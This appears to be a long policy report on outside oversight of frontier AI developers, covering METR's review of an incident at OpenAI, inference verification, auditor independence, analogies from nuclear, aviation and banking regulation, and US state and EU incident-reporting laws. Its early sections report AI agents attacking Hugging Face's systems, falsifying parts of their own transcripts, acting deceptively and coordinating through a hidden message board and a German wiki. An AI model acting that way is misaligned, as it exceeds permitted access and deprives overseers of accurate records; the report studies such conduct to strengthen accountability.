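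The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask staff for any further data. They also could not run new tests on the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to that model too.

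Wijk and colleagues checked how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to resets of the agents' working environments, and some transcripts seemed to end early. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The researchers saw no sign of larger falsification, but could not rule it out.

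The comparison of messages with transcripts shows how an outsider can test a company's records. A developer that hands over two sets of data would have to alter both consistently to hide something, which is harder than altering one. But both sets came from OpenAI, and the comparison could not reveal an incident missing from both.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers did not notice their own AI agents lying, but were not confident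 that they would have caught it.

One improvement would be to have models from several developers read the same transcripts and to examine where they disagree. This would not remove the problem, since different models can miss the same things, but a model that had no part in an incident is a more reliable source on it.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting decisions. They stand by their findings, and their frankness makes the findings more believable. But a developer can influence investigators without asking for any changes, because it can decline to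 invite anyone next time.

The Decoder reported that METR has urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, which is a large part of any root cause. In September, Fortune (2026) described a separate episode in which OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Researchers inferred from the evidence that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down, and OpenAI had apparently not disclosed the episode. Outsiders could discover it because the agents had left traces on someone else's website.

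Outside testers have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI to test how well each company monitors its own AI agents. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes the work at Anthropic.

### When Anthropic must let reviewers in

METR did its reviews by agreement. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if someone who had only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The company said in August that none of its models was capable enough to qualify.

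Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. Even the heaviest redactions trigger a review only if the model is capable enough, so Anthropic could publish a fully redacted appendix in February without having to show it to an outside reviewer.

Under the capability condition, Anthropic avoids a compulsory review by concluding that its models can't automate research. In its May review, METR found the published evidence for a very similar conclusion inadequate. METR agreed with that conclusion, so there is little reason to think that Anthropic wrongly avoided a review in February. But the same weak evidence could matter much more for a later model that is closer to being able to automate research.

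If a review becomes compulsory, Anthropic must send the report to at least one reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and ask for public comments within 30 days. The trust must approve the reviewers. They can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff, and their organisation's income should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. They must assess the redactions and say whether the report contains enough information to judge the risks. Unlike METR in its pilot reviews, they could publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information.

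The trust can request a review of only part of a report and can keep the review private, but it had not requested any review by August 2026. The blogger thezvi thought it should request one next time at the latest. A private review of the redacted material on weight security would be a sensible start, because the trust could learn whether the hidden caveats were serious without revealing them to attackers.

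Anthropic also promises to have an outside party check, roughly once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check could establish that the company published its reports on time and sent them to the right people, but it would not cover whether the reports were correct.

### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, which removes one reason to go easy on them, but they do need access to the models, and other governments can affect that. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.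 Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared.

The UK institute could still test the models after their release, but an early tester can find a faulty safeguard before millions of people have access to the model. The institute has been particularly good at finding such faults, so losing early access would weaken one of the better outside checks on misuse. It would have less effect on what outsiders know about how developers protect model weights, which institutes rarely examine in public.

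Independent evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, as Amodei promised in September. The company has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such arrangements, including who should pay the evaluators, what they should see and how to protect their independence.

Embedded evaluators could see evidence that a company would not think, or want, to put in a report. METR had to ask whether anyone had failed to answer the survey question, whereas an embedded evaluator could have read the answers. Evaluators could also watch the company make a decision, such as whether security is good enough to resume training, and compare it with the later public account. But people who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators and having someone outside the company review their work would help. The most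 important term of the arrangement is probably whether evaluators can publish findings that the company dislikes.

### What technical proof can establish

Outsiders can check a few claims by computation, without trusting the developer's staff. A developer can run its weights through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes completely if any number in the file changes. An auditor can record the fingerprint of a model it tests, and later pick some of the answers customers received and recompute them using weights with the same fingerprint. If the answers match, customers were getting the model the auditor tested. The auditor also needs a record of the model's random choices, and must allow for small rounding differences between chips.

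The auditor can learn a lot from a small sample. If the auditor checks a random fraction *f* of all answers, and *k* answers came from a different model, the chance of catching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

An auditor who checks one answer in a thousand has about a 10 per cent chance of catching at least one substitution if 100 answers are substituted, 63 per cent if 1,000 are, and over 99 per cent if 5,000 are. A developer or intruder could therefore substitute a few answers undetected, but could not replace the model for everyone without being caught.

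Anthropic's prototype does a version of this on its live service. The company first called the project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it thinks it can achieve high assurance in several ways and the old name suggested only one. Anthropic currently runs the check itself, so it is mainly Anthropic that is reassured. Outsiders would benefit only if someone independent held the fingerprint and chose the sample.

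Even then, the check would not reveal theft. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so every answer would still match after a spy had copied the weights. The check would also have missed Anthropic's filter failure, because contractors were getting answers from the right model with the filters off. And if someone had tampered with the weights before the auditor took the fingerprint, the check would confirm only that customers were receiving the tampered version.

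Hardware attestation is more relevant to the problem Habryka raised. A chip with this feature signs a statement of which software it has loaded, using a secret key built in by its manufacturer. A developer could wait to send its weights to a cloud company's machine until it received a valid statement that the machine was running approved software, which would keep the weights encrypted in memory. The cloud company's staff would then have much more trouble copying them. The developer would still have to trust the manufacturer and the approved software, and a skilled team with physical access to the chip might bypass both the chip's and the software's protections.

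The same technology can protect auditors' secrets. Evaluators who test a model through its owner's service normally have to reveal their questions, and the owner could then train the model to do well on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in August in which AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, without seeing Google's secrets. Earlier trials of similar methods with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only small systems not in commercial use, so testing a leading model was an advance. But the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process, and the trial examined how the model behaves, not how well Google guards it.

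### Who pays, and who might leak

Auditors who depend on the companies they examine have failed badly in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors would find this dependence hard to avoid because there are few frontier developers. A specialist firm with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income by offending one.

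METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for its assessments. But it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, without which it could not have done its six days of work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all such ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, they say, someone other than the company should pay for the audit. An industry levy paid into a common fund, with an independent body assigning the auditors, would achieve this, though companies might still try to influence that body.

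A leading developer should be able to afford the fees easily. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost a little over 1 per cent of RAND's estimate for training GPT-4, and newer models probably cost far more to train. Finding people qualified to audit weight security is likely to be harder, because they have to understand both AI systems and state hacking, and the developers are competing to hire the same people.

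Companies also worry that auditors will leak secrets. An audit adds less to that risk when more people already know the secret. Suppose, as before, that each person has an independent 0.5 per cent chance per year of leaking it. If 200 employees have read the full Risk Report, adding ten auditors raises the chance of a leak within a year from about 63 to 65 per cent. If only five engineers know the details of a weakness, adding ten auditors raises it from about 2.5 to 7 per cent. Fear of leaks is therefore a poor reason to keep auditors away from a document that hundreds of staff have read, though it does justify showing the most closely held details to only one or two of them.

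Brundage and colleagues propose precautions such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors. These precautions matter more if one firm audits several developers, because a spy who broke into that firm's files could learn the weaknesses of the whole industry. They would not prevent every accident. Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute were both testing developers' models when those models got into other people's systems, so developers have reason to check their auditors' security too.

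## How nuclear power, aviation and banking share weaknesses without publishing them

Regulators of nuclear plants, airlines and banks learn about many weaknesses that they never publish in full. In the United States, special forces troops help plan mock attacks on nuclear plants, and pilots report their own mistakes to NASA. In Britain, banks hire hackers to break into their working systems, and regulators receive the results. Someone outside the company sees the details, while the public gets totals, general lessons or anonymous accounts.

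### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant must be able to defeat an enemy whose characteristics, equipment and tactics the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in its "design-basis threat". A 2005 law requires the NRC to stage mock attacks at least every three years and to limit any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how inspectors tested plants' defenses in 2025. They walked around the site, counted its defenders and used a model of the plant to play through attacks. They then planned attacks on its likely weak points with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force carried out these attacks with simulated weapons, trying to "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. One group of guards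 fought the mock attackers while another kept protecting the plant from real threats.

The NRC ran 33 of these exercises in 2025. It rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Congress receives the details in a separate, non-public document. For an individual plant, the public can see only whether a security finding was "green" (very low significance) or worse. The NRC withholds the details of the worse ones so that attackers cannot use them.

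A plant that does badly must put temporary protections in place while it works on a lasting repair. For serious findings, the NRC can add inspections, fine the owner or order the plant to shut down. But the NRC classed all eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025 as green, so anyone who followed only the colours would not know that a plant's guards had failed. The yearly totals are much more informative, and they don't help an attacker choose a target.

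The best evidence that mock-attack tests work is that fewer plants now fail them. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026), a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes as a critic. He reports that by 1998 mock attackers had achieved their goal at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He puts the failure rate today at about 5 to 10 per cent a year. Easier tests probably don't explain the improvement, because the NRC made the assumed attacking force larger after the attacks of September 2001. Stricter rules after 2001 may explain some of it.

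Lyman's history also shows how vulnerable such a programme is to pressure from the industry it tests. According to Lyman, plant owners were embarrassed by the early results and pressed the NRC to end the tests, which it did in 1998. The official who led the tests objected, and managers overruled him. Dissenting staff leaked the dispute to the press, and the NRC then restored the tests. The owners proposed running the tests themselves while the NRC watched, and the NRC was close to agreeing when the 2001 attacks made the idea politically impossible.

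The idea of letting plant owners run their own security drills has returned. In April 2026 the commissioners approved phasing out NRC-led drills by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After that, the NRC will observe a single exercise run by the plant's owner. Two months before the vote, NRC staff had recommended two exercises per inspection in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), because one may end quickly or test only a single line of attack. The staff also wanted to cut direct inspection hours by about half. The NRC says its new inspection procedures will help inspectors better judge a plant's performance.

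An owner that plans the mock attack on its own nuclear plant can make the attack easier to defeat without falsifying anything. The failure rate would then fall, and the public would have trouble telling whether security had improved or the tests had become easier. The public therefore needs to know who designs the tests, even if it sees only a summary of the results.

A public review of a regulator is one way to let outsiders judge its inspectors without showing them the plants' weaknesses. The NRC's computer security inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, yet the staff proposed doing them every three years instead of every two. The staff reasoned that a new requirement was bound to produce many findings at first and that plants were now complying better. In June 2026 the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), which examines the regulator itself,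 published a review with nine recommendations for improving these inspections.

### Inspections by invitation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sends experts to review a country's nuclear security only if its government asks. The government chooses from five modules, which cover national rules, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material and computer security. The government receives a confidential report with recommendations, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, a collection of 100 good practices from the first 100 reviews.

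Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security* reports that experts from eight countries and one IAEA employee reviewed Romania's rules and visited a power plant and a fuel factory. The public can find out who went and what they examined, but not which weaknesses they found. Even the IAEA's published collection contains only things that countries do well.

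Governments find it easier to invite inspectors who can't punish or embarrass them, and some invite them back. Nuclear Engineering International reported on a follow-up mission to Switzerland that completed a cycle begun in 2018. Return visits suggest that governments find the advice useful, but they are weak evidence about nuclear security as a whole, because a government with something to hide doesn't have to invite inspectors.

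### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

NASA's *CALLBACK*, a safety newsletter, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to that crash. The system opened in April 1976. NASA runs it with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send in reports. InvestigateWest reported that they are willing to admit mistakes to NASA because it understands flying but can't punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the analysts who read the reports together have more than 175,000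 hours of flying experience.

NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA's rules bar it from using a report against the person who sent it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. When the FAA learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar records, it can record the violation but will usually waive the penalty if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or a lack of basic competence, according to *FAR DECODED*, Angle of Attack's guide for pilots.

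The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to Wiles in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA sends alerts about urgent problems to regulators and companies that can fix them, and puts anonymised accounts in a public database. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it cannot order anyone to act on them.

Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports doesn't reliably show how often something happens. A pilot who thinks the FAA noticed a mistake has an extra reason to report it, and two members of one crew may describe the same event. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows this problem in a similar programme that the foundation runs. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation thought the season, better safety or lower participation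 might explain the drop.

Nobody can say how many crashes ASRS has prevented, since American flying became safer for many reasons over the same fifty years, but the volume of reports shows that people trust it. The government has also copied the arrangement for railways, with NASA again acting as the intermediary between the regulator and the industry. ASRS is particularly useful because it takes reports from individuals. A mechanic may know about a fault that the airline's managers haven't noticed or would prefer not to mention.

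### Attacks on working banks

Britain's financial regulators have used a testing programme called CBEST since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out the steps:

1. The regulator asks a bank to take the test, and the bank chooses a small group of staff to manage it in secret.
2. The bank hires an accredited company to work out who would plausibly attack it, and how.
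3. A second accredited company carries out those attacks on the bank's live systems, while the bank's security team responds as it would to real intruders.
4. The bank gives the results to the regulator, normally unredacted, along with a plan for repairs.
5. The regulator supervises the repairs, then combines the lessons from many tests into a report that names no bank.

Since banks pay their own testers, they might prefer lenient ones. The regulators try to prevent this by requiring accreditation and questioning banks that use the same company twice in a row.

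The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) draws on 13 tests, in which testers imitating attackers succeeded with 469 tactics, about 36 per test. Some banks had unpatched systems, staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets, or helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. Testers most often imitated states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. British banks are therefore tested against the kinds of attacker that Anthropic says it can't stop.

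CBEST is clearly good at finding weaknesses, but it is less clear that the published lessons get other banks to fix theirs. The Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2022) summarised more than 350 findings from 14 firms. *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) "again" stressed basic security practices, and the 2025 edition still described some of the gaps as foundational. The regulators may have tested different banks each year, so this doesn't mean that banks ignored their own results. But a general warning about passwords evidently has less effect than a supervisor asking a particular bank whether it has fixed its own password weaknesses.

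The European Central Bank and national central banks in the EU published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Countries could choose whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, made such tests compulsory for selected financial firms, usually at least every three years. The firm gives the authorities a summary of the findings and a repair plan. The authorities then attest that the firm carried out the test properly, whether or not it kept the attackers out. Authorities in other EU countries can rely on this attestation instead of requiring their own test.

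### A warning about encryption without the details

In December 2026, US officials had to warn the owners of a vast number of computers about weaknesses the officials didn't want to describe. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had found problems affecting some encryption in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of the agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

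The officials did not identify the weak methods. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, so many readers couldn't tell whether the warning concerned the same research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 3 December that the warning concerned different research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quoted the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and "valid". Whitehouse declined to name the affected methods and said his agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels.

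On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government about them and consulted it on what to disclose. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new American post-quantum standards, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact discovery dates.

There was a good case for withholding the mathematics, because system owners can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old methods, while attackers would benefit greatly from the details. Outsiders also had some reason to believe the warning. A second government had called the discovery valid, although it did not say whether it had checked the work itself. Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Doing so is expensive,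 so they probably believed the problem was real.

But the officials handled the announcement badly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that even security experts struggled to judge the danger, while cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in security companies rose. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Officials and companies later said publicly that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's paper and left the new standards intact. They could probably have said so on the first day without helping an attacker.

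The public also can't tell whose interests the secrecy serves. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well, so it may have its own reasons to keep a weakness quiet. The state hackers that Anthropic says it cannot stop might steal the companies' notes on the weaknesses, or the model that found them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

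### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who looks for weaknesses | Who sees the details | What the public sees | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | The NRC, with owners due to take over the exercises after 2028 | The owner, the NRC and Congress | Yearly totals, and a rough grade for each plant | Repairs, with fines or closure possible |
| IAEA missions | Foreign experts, by invitation | The host government and the IAEA | Who visited and what they examined | Advice, and perhaps a later visit |
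| ASRS | People who work in aviation | NASA | Anonymised accounts, which NASA has not verified | Alerts to those who can fix the problem |
| CBEST | Accredited companies that the bank hires | The bank, its testers and its regulators | Lessons that name no bank | Repairs under supervision |
| TIBER-EU and DORA | Mostly outside testers, with some in-house testing allowed | The firm and its testers, with a summary for the authorities | Little about any one firm | A repair plan |
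| Encryption warning | AI developers | The developers and some governments | Advice to change methods | Faster replacement of old encryption |

### Testing without a pass mark

The NRC has defined the attacker a plant must defeat, so it can say when a plant has failed. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. RAND's security levels come closest, but its experts disagreed about what the top levels require. A regulator that copied the nuclear tests would first have to resolve that disagreement or choose a standard that many experts thought was wrong.

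CBEST would be easier to copy, because it has no pass mark. The testers work out who would attack a particular bank, imitate those attackers and report how far they got. At Anthropic, they would presumably put foreign states near the top of the list. Anthropic already admits that it can't stop foreign states, but the test could still show how long the testers went unnoticed and which controls slowed them down.

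The timetable would have to change, though, because AI developers change their systems every month, while guards and fences stay much the same for three years. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for some contractors for about eleven months. A single test on a random date would have had a 31 per cent chance of falling within that period in a three-year cycle, and a 92 per cent chance in a one-year cycle. The protections around model weights probably change more slowly than the models, so a yearly test attack on them, with extra tests after major changes, would be a reasonable start.

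### Too few companies for anonymity

Bank regulators can describe a weakness without revealing which bank has it. This is much harder with five AI developers. Suppose a public report said that three of the five kept stray copies of their weights on poorly protected servers. A thief who chose a developer at random would have a 60 per cent chance of picking one with the problem. If three unnamed banks out of 300 had a similar weakness, the chance would be 1 per cent.

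The tester could wait until all three had repaired the fault, or combine several years of results. It could also add the cloud companies that host the models and the contractors that test them, which would enlarge the group and cover some places where things have gone wrong. Yearly totals like the NRC's would be safer than detailed lessons, but with so few developers even a total can reveal which ones failed, as it would if all five did.

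An AI version of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would have the same difficulty keeping reports anonymous. Removing the developer's name from an account of agents sharing a secret message board would not have hidden OpenAI's identity for long. A neutral body could still send a short warning to other developers' security teams and leave the account out of any public database. It would receive far fewer reports than NASA does, so its staff could follow up on each one but would find it harder to spot patterns.

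The promise of immunity would also have to be different. The FAA can offer to waive a penalty because it licenses pilots and can punish them. AI engineers need no licence, and an engineer who reports a fault is more likely to fear being fired or sued, so the protection would have to bind the employer. ASRS's exclusions are worth copying, so that a developer who deliberately leaves a filter off can't escape the consequences by reporting it within ten days.

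### Keeping secrets from rivals

Banks compete too, but they can give CBEST results to a regulator without giving them to one another, and AI developers could do the same. British regulators also encourage banks to rotate testers, which reduces reliance on any one of them. This would be harder to copy because it requires several good testing companies, and few people are qualified to test AI developers.

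The IAEA's missions may seem the easiest model to copy, since a developer could invite experts without any new law. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face attack, and, as in the IAEA's missions, the host helped decide what the visitors could examine. The IAEA can draw its experts from other countries' nuclear programmes, but many of the people best qualified to inspect OpenAI work for other AI developers, and what they learned there could help their employers compete.

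The encryption warning is a useful model for flaws that users can avoid without understanding them. If several developers ran the same faulty software, an official could tell them all to install an update by Friday and explain the flaw later. Such a warning doesn't help much when one company is missing a security control around its model weights, because its customers have nothing to install.

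## What the law makes developers report, and to whom

California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to report certain safety incidents to the state. But a developer has to report a theft of those weights only if it leads to death or injury. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same gap, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Of the rules written for frontier developers, only the European Union's now cover a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

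### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control.

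The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders. The law sets no minimum security standard, and developers don't have to name the attackers they cannot stop. Anthropic's admission about state hackers therefore goes beyond what California requires. Meta's promise to protect its models as far as is "commercially practicable" might well be enough to comply.

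Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

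The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

OpenAI probably did not have to report its models' attack on Hugging Face under these definitions. Nobody was hurt, so only the definition about deception could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but California would have to show that the agents deceived the company and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. OpenAI could also argue that the attack happened during a test of hacking, and California could reply that this was not a test of deception.

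Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This matters for models such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company uses but does not sell.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

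### New York and Illinois

New York's governor negotiated changes to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before signing it in December 2025, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies much of SB 53, including its definitions of an incident. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and they report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules and may consider requiring more disclosure. Developers must also describe their security practices "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 lacks and that could make a vague framework harder to defend.

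The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In a large company, that moment can be hard to identify. At OpenAI, staff noticed warning signs weeks before the company's leaders understood them. A short deadline won't help much if the people who notice such signs don't tell the people who know about the law.

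New York weakened the act before finishing it. The maximum fines were originally $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (IAPP), and are now $1 million and $3 million. The final version also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (MultiState). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) attributes the loss of audits to months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

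Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028. They must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. The fines match those in New York's law.

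The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text (the version that passed its first chamber), gives auditors access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

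Auditors check whether the developer has met the act's requirements and whether its internal controls are adequate to meet them. They don't have to judge whether the security it promised is any good. A developer that promised to stop only amateurs could presumably pass and get a better report than one that promised to stop criminal syndicates and narrowly failed. NYU's researchers note that Illinois faced fierce lobbying from technology companies, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported all three state laws.

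### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must provide adequate cybersecurity for them and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

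A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the act.

The code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

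- **Two days** for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A thief who copied a model's weights might not use them for months. The code would require the developer to tell the AI Office within five days of learning of the theft, in time to warn others, but the three state laws would not require the developer to tell officials until somebody was hurt.

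Signatories must also set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their protections are meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. No American state requires this. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, but the code's reference to insiders makes no such exception. The AI Office gets the full framework, but signatories have to publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. European officials may therefore know much more than the public about which attackers each company expects to stop.

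| | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Above 10^26 | Usually above 10^25 |
| What developers publish about security | Practices for protecting unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" | The same as California | A summary, where needed |
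| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable, if serious |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Sensitive details in public summaries |
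| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Keeping the details from attackers

All three states let developers redact what they publish for the reasons listed in the table. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, but a developer could call almost any unflattering detail about its defences a matter of cybersecurity. No official has to approve a redaction before publication.

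Because developers must keep the full text, their redactions might be checked later. If a state sued a developer in 2029 over something it had published in 2027, the state's lawyers could ask a court to order the developer to produce the missing passages. Illinois's auditors will be able to read those passages routinely, without a lawsuit, but the Illinois officials who receive the audit report will get a redacted copy of it.

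Incident reports are secret by default. California, New York and Illinois exempt them from public-records requests, although officials can share them with other parts of government. California also exempts the summaries about internal use and reports from employees. Its Legislature exempted all three because they might "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". In the EU, officials who receive such information must protect trade secrets and other confidential material.

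The public will instead get yearly totals of reported incidents, with the names removed. California's are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. California's first report may be very short, because the definitions cover so few incidents. A total of zero would mean that no developer had reported an incident with injuries, a catastrophe or dangerous deception, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that no developer had been hacked.

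### The filter failure as a test case

Anthropic dealt with its eleven-month filter failure in April 2026 and disclosed it on 14 August. If the failure had been a critical safety incident under SB 53, the company would have had to tell California by 15 May, even if it had discovered the failure on 30 April. A 72-hour deadline would have expired by 3 May.

The failure almost certainly didn't meet the law's definition of an incident that developers must report. Nobody touched the weights, Anthropic found no clear misuse, and no model escaped or deceived the company. New York's and Illinois's laws were not in force, but they use the same definition and would not have covered the failure either.

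| Rule | In force in April 2026? | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | Yes | No, since no listed harm occurred |
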